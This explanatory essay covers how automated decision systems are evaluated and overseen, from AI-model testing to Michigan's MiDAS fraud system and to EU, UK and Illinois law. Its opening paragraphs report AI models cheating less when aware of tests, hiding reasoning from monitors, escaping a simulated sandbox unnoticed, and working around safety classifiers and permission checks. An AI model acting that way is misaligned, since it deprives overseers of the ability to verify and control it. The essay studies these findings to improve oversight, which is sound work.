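Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI tested them after the incident, but that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the tests. An automated check would give the newer models the same passing score in either case.

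Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a good way to tell whether it suspected a test, but this is becoming less reliable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In AISI's tests, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can work out that much without writing it down could also recognise a test without showing it in the text.

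A laboratory also can't assume that monitors will catch what its tests missed after a model is released. AISI had models try to get out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version of the sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all episodes. The model tested was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a release check should test how well the planned monitors catch the new model.

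Evidence from real work avoids part of the problem, because real tasks give the model fewer cues that it is being tested. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs showed the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or starting other agents with permission checks off. That could still mean almost 1,000 cases in 10 million outputs. But internal use already exposes the company to the model, so the company needs some evidence of safety before internal use begins.

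Laboratories can also make their tests more realistic, for example by removing inconsistencies in the simulated tools that reveal the test to the model. They can also measure the effect of awareness by telling the model about the test, as peralice did, and hold the release if it then behaves much better. A limit of 10 percentage points would have stopped Fable 5.2, whose cheating fell by 27 points, but passed Fable 5.1, even though it cheated more often than Fable 5.2 both with and without the warning. The check would therefore also need a limit on how often a model cheats when it hasn't been told.

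## What does the law require before a machine may decide alone?

In October 2013, Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to run its unemployment benefits and detect fraudulent claims. The $47 million system was meant to work without human intervention, according to a state report cited in FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). For nearly two years it found people guilty of fraud, usually without anyone checking the case first.

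MiDAS compared people's claims with the wages employers reported. But people claim benefits by the week, and many employers report wages only by the quarter. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job, and honestly claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $6,500. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so the worker appears to have worked the whole time. This kind of averaging was behind 72 percent of the fraud findings the agency had reversed by May 2017 in one stage of its later review, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

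Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also point to a failure in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. It also sent suspects a questionnaire. According to the claims before a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS automatically found fraud if someone didn't reply within ten days, and many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking.

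Michigan's penalty was 400 percent of the supposed fraud, the highest in the country, according to a document on the Maryland General Assembly's website. Someone accused of taking $5,000 would owe $25,000, including the repayment. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds, and refer people for prosecution if they didn't pay. A state audit described in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it had accused them. Poor notice also made people miss the deadline to appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

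The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and then reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a penalty and not appealed. State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |

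Overall, the agency reversed about 70 percent of the findings, and it said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The 93 percent error rate that many accounts give comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Both figures describe the system's precision, because they give the share of fraud findings that were wrong, but they don't show what share of honest claimants it accused.

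A reversal also doesn't prove that someone was innocent. When a finding rested on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers didn't. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS could detect a mismatch between two records, but a mismatch doesn't establish the intent that fraud requires.

Even if some of the reversed findings were correct, MiDAS was far too inaccurate for penalties this large. If a missed fraud costs the public $5,000 and a wrong accusation costs an honest person $25,000, the cost rule allows action only when the chance of fraud is above 83 percent. Judging by the review, that chance was about 15 percent for findings made by the computer alone.

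People whose money the state had taken sued in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2019, Michigan's Supreme Court kept the case alive by ruling that the time limit for suing started when the state took a person's money. In 2022, it ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for taking their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a chance to respond. The state settled for $20 million. People had waited nearly nine years for the settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

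### Which checks would have exposed the fault?

Before the system began to act on its findings, an investigator could have checked 20 of them against weekly pay records. If only 15 percent of findings were sound, the chance that at least half of the 20 would hold up is about 1 in 4,000. This check would have taken a few days, and a longer period in shadow mode would have shown which kinds of cases the system got wrong.

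Comparing two workers with the same quarterly earnings would have revealed the cause. One worker might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks and then claim benefits honestly, while another earns $500 a week for all 13 weeks and hides it. Both employers would report $6,500 for the quarter, so a system that reads only quarterly totals has to treat the two workers alike. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the system needed weekly wages or a person who would ask for them.

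Neither test would have revealed that people weren't getting the questionnaires. The state could have discovered this by applying the system to 1 percent of cases at first and having staff telephone everyone it accused. The computer made about 40,000 findings on its own, so this would have taken roughly 400 calls.

Adding an investigator would have been a weak safeguard on its own, since the agency later reversed 44 percent of the findings that investigators had seen. Investigators may still have prevented many errors, but MiDAS selected their cases, which may have differed from the start from those handled without an investigator.

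Waiting for appeals was an even weaker check. People appealed in 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total, even though thousands of dollars were often at stake. Open Minds reports that appeals upheld the fraud finding only 8 percent of the time. Appealed cases aren't typical of all cases, but a figure this low should have been enough to stop the automatic penalties until somebody had read a random sample of cases.

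### When advice counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's unemployment benefit clearly meets that test, but blocking a programmer's command to delete a folder almost certainly doesn't, so the rule doesn't cover most of the blocks that coding agents meet.

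The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects people's rights. Under the first two exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The regulation's preamble mentions preventing fraud and tax evasion as a reason a law might authorise automated decisions. A European country could therefore have passed a law allowing a system like MiDAS, but only with much better safeguards than Michigan's.

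An organisation might try to avoid the ban by having a person approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a version of this in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. A bank refused an applicant, who asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

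The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't made the decision.

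A monitor that only advises can therefore count as making decisions under the GDPR, even if a person sees every case. It's enough that reviewers come to follow its score, and the operator doesn't have to change a setting.

The court set no rate of agreement above which reviewers rely too strongly on a score, and a high rate can't by itself show that they do. Suppose a monitor is right about 90 percent of the people it flags. Careful reviewers would overrule about 10 percent of its flags. If they overrule only 1 percent, they are letting at least nine in ten of its mistakes through. But if the monitor were right 99 percent of the time, overruling 1 percent could reflect excellent review. To show that its reviewers really decide, an operator should plant some wrong flags among the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. Guidance from European data protection authorities also requires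 reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the result.

People need to understand a decision before they can contest it. In February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that a person is entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If Michigan had followed such a rule, the worker might have learned from a letter that the system had spread five weeks' pay over 13, and could have seen the mistake at once.

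### Appeals and human oversight in the EU

The Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove posts automatically, but they may not decide users' complaints solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise those decisions. Users have at least six months to complain about a removal or a suspended account. Small companies are mostly exempt from these complaint rules. Platforms must also give the user reasons for the original decision and state whether they used automation.

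This rule requires a person at the stage where a machine is most likely to repeat its own mistake, but it helps only users who complain. At the rate in YouTube's figures from spring 2020, users would complain about roughly 3 in 100 removals. "Supervise" could also mean reading each complaint in full or spending a few seconds approving a recommendation, and the SCHUFA ruling shows why the difference matters.

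The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used for benefit checks, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

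The Act has gaps that matter for monitors. Its high-risk list covers credit scoring but expressly leaves out AI that detects financial fraud, so a bank's payment monitor isn't on it. The list also doesn't include the safety filters on AI models or the classifiers in coding agents. The Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. If MiDAS only averaged wages and applied fixed rules, it might not have counted as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't have this gap, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

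A high-risk system must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which its developer must declare in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum, but a benefits agency could compare the declared figure with its own results if it knew which cases the developer had tested.

### What Britain changed in 2025

Britain kept the GDPR's rule on automated decisions when it left the EU, but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide a human to intervene when asked. Strict limits remain on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

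A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. A clerk's approval should still not count as meaningful involvement if the clerk approves every recommendation without reading it. The main change is for organisations that openly let a machine decide. They used to have to qualify for an exception first, but now they can usually go ahead and handle objections afterwards.

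Michigan's experience is a good reason to worry about safeguards that depend on people objecting. An agency that relies on the new British rule should check that its letters arrive and that people understand them, and it should review a random sample of uncontested decisions.

### The British standards for accuracy

Laws rarely put a number on how accurate a monitor must be. European payment-fraud limits do, but they cover only fraud that gets through. Britain now has minimum standards of accuracy for software that detects terrorist content and child sexual abuse, but they work quite differently from a limit on errors.

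The Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom, the British communications regulator, the power to order an online service to use such software. The order can cover public posts and, for child abuse content, private messages too. Ofcom or a body it appoints must first accredit the software against standards that the government has approved. Publication of the UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) followed on 4 September, after advice from Ofcom. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

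The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), from May, have four principles:

| Principle | What the developer has to show | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Tested accuracy, good test data, repeatable results and checks against expert judgement | 30% |
| Fairness | A search for bias, careful data processing and decisions that people can understand | 30% |
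| Robustness | Secure development, steady results over time, recovery from failures and resistance to attack | 30% |
| Maintainability | Safe updates, regular monitoring, good records and attention to customers' feedback | 10% |

The principles break down into 16 objectives, and the developer answers questions on each. An answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or appears misleading. The score for an objective is the percentage of available points earned.

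Under the draft, a tool must score at least 80 on the performance metrics objective, 40 on each of the other objectives, 60 on each principle and 60 overall. The overall minimum is redundant, because a tool that scores at least 60 on every principle can't have a weighted average below 60.

Ofcom gives five sample questions for performance metrics. A score of 80 would take 20 of the 25 points, so a developer needs full marks on at least four questions. Full marks on the main question require independent verification of the results on large and varied data, which is a demanding test of the evidence. But where the pass mark is 40, a developer could pass with full marks on two of five questions and nothing on the other three. If the objective on attacks had five questions, a tool could pass it with no usable evidence on three of them, as long as it did well enough elsewhere to reach 60 for robustness.

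Developers have to report the false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum for it. Suppose a platform's users share 10 million images a day, 100 of which show child abuse, and two tools each catch 90 of those 100. The first tool has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and wrongly flags about 10,000 images a day. The second has a rate of 0.001 percent and wrongly flags about 100. Both could earn full marks if their developers had measured these rates thoroughly and explained why the tool suited its intended use. A more accurate tool would earn 1 point on the main question if it had been tested only on a small set of the developer's own images.

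An assessor might still reject a very inaccurate tool as unsuitable. Accreditation doesn't oblige anyone to use a tool, since Ofcom must separately decide whether an order requiring its use is necessary and proportionate. But the name "minimum standards of accuracy" is misleading, because the system mostly grades how well a developer has measured and managed the tool's errors.

### Why Ofcom doesn't require independent tests

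In December 2024, Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* proposed an audit of every tool and, as a possible second stage, independent performance tests. An outside tester would have run tools of the same kind on the same data. The tests could have set pass marks for metrics listed in Ofcom's annexes, which might have produced a real limit on errors. But Ofcom's final advice backed the audit and rejected compulsory independent tests, as MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports.

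In its replies to the consultation, Ofcom says it prefers flexible standards to a fixed test, partly because whether a post counts as terrorist content can depend on its context. Ofcom also has to accredit a tool before it knows which service might use it, so a result from one test set may not apply to that service. It intends to consider compatibility tests later, when it has a particular platform in mind.

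Building a test set is also difficult in practice. The National Crime Agency asked who would supply, check and legally store a set that contained real abuse images. Ofcom would also have to choose the balance of harmful and harmless images, and it points out that a realistic set would be mostly harmless. Such a set would have to be very large to measure how often harmful images are missed.

Ofcom also considered making developers run their own tests on a set database. It decided against this because it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run the tests honestly or had processed the data to improve their scores. This is a sound objection to self-testing, but it supports independent tests, in which somebody else runs the software. The audit has the same weakness, because it relies on evidence that developers submit, and Ofcom can give misleading evidence no marks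 only if it notices that the evidence is misleading.

The best answer to the problem of context would be to use two tests. An independent test could set a maximum false positive rate for ordinary images that no service should remove, such as family photographs. A second test on the platform's own traffic could then show whether the tool is good enough there. The first test wouldn't require anyone to store illegal images, because measuring a false positive rate requires only harmless ones.

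Ofcom accredits individual products, so approval of one image-matching tool doesn't cover another that uses the same method. As of May, it had not decided how software updates would affect accreditation.

### Is "appropriate" accuracy too vague?

Ofcom can also make platforms use automated detection through its codes of practice, which set out how services can meet their duties under the Online Safety Act. In June 2025, it proposed that certain larger platforms should find out whether suitable software existed to detect fraud, grooming, child abuse images and encouragement of suicide, and use it if so. The software would have to strike an "appropriate balance between precision and recall", where recall is the share of harmful content that it catches. People would review an "appropriate proportion" of what it detected.

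In SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), the internet lawyer Graham Smith objects to the word "appropriate" in Ofcom's proposals. The proposals listed factors for a platform to consider, such as how common the harm was and how many detections were false, but didn't specify how many false detections were too many. Two similar platforms could therefore consider every factor and reach opposite conclusions about how much lawful speech they could remove.

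Smith argues mainly from the rule of law. Under European human rights law, a restriction on speech must be "prescribed by law", so people have to be able to foresee roughly how it will apply to them. A court asks whether the restriction is proportionate only after it passes that test. A strict numerical rule might be far too harsh, but people would know what it was and a court could judge it. If each platform chooses its own level of accuracy, users can't predict whether a post is likely to disappear, and Smith doubts that a court could assess whether the system is proportionate.

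Smith also points out that "review" needn't mean review by a person. A platform must treat a detection only as a reason to suspect illegal content, and must then investigate further. But if people have to review only some detections, a second automated system could apparently judge the rest, and the proposals set no accuracy level for that system either.

Smith quotes Ofcom's case for flexibility, which is that platforms differ in their risks and software makes different mistakes on each. One platform might try to catch as much as possible and use more human reviewers to remove the false alarms, while another might choose higher precision to protect users' rights. Ofcom accepted that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services, but concluded that the proposals were proportionate overall, given the seriousness of the harms and the other safeguards. Smith concedes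 that Ofcom has a hard task, since it also has to avoid dictating the technology.

Base rates support Ofcom on one point, which is that a single limit on false positives would be tolerable on some platforms and terrible on others. Suppose every platform had to use software that wrongly flags at most 0.1 percent of legal posts and misses 10 percent of illegal ones. For software at that limit, about 47 percent of detections would be correct on a platform where 1 post in 1,000 is illegal, but less than 1 percent would be correct where 1 in 100,000 is illegal.

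The law could instead require, for example, that at least 95 percent of the posts a platform removes after review are illegal, as measured by independent checks of a random sample. Platforms could meet that requirement with better software, a higher threshold or more reviewers, so they would keep most of the flexibility that Ofcom wants. A court would also have a number to judge. Users still couldn't be sure what would happen to a particular post, so the requirement would answer Smith's point about proportionality better than the one about foreseeability. Publishing the thresholds and examples of borderline decisions would help with foreseeability, but it would also help people evade the software.

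### What Ofcom decided in November 2026

Ofcom's final decisions were much narrower than its proposals. In a statement dated 16 November 2026, now included in *Online Safety* (2025), Ofcom recommends that certain services use software to detect previously unidentified child abuse images. It also extends the matching of known abuse images to more services, including pornography sites, and recommends matching for terrorist content.

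Ofcom dropped the plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect child abuse images. Ofcom will consult in spring 2027 on proposals to detect a broader range of harms. The new duty to look for unknown images covers only content that users share publicly. If Parliament approves the measures, they will take effect in February 2027.

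This is a sensible place to start, because an image of child abuse is illegal in almost any context. A message about an investment might be fraud or an honest offer, and software often can't determine which from the message alone. The narrower scope doesn't fully answer Smith, though. A classifier for new images has to classify pictures that no person has assessed, such as a family photograph of a child in the bath, and it will sometimes be wrong.

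Wrong detections will also do more harm under the new rules, because platforms must permanently ban adults they discover sharing child abuse images. Victims are exempt, and people who quickly report unwanted images may be too. Given how much people lost in the wrongful bans on Facebook and Instagram, a ban should require stronger evidence than hiding an image for an hour while somebody checks it.

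The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's announcement, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), says that a platform can remove content that matches known images without anyone having to see it first. The announcement presents this as an advantage, and it is one for child abuse images because it spares reviewers from seeing them. The argument is weaker for terrorist videos because journalists share them too.

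Ofcom has the power to order the use of a particular tool, but Martin reports that by mid-November, two months after the accuracy standards came into force, it hadn't announced that any tool had been accredited.

### Annual audits in Illinois

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first American state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

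An annual audit could find a laboratory that doesn't follow its own safety procedures, but the monitor an auditor examines in January may be used on a different model by June. The auditor should therefore look at how the laboratory approves updates and retest a few chosen at random. The auditor should also run the monitor on cases the laboratory hasn't seen, since an auditor who only reviews the laboratory's documents could pass a monitor that blocks the wrong people.
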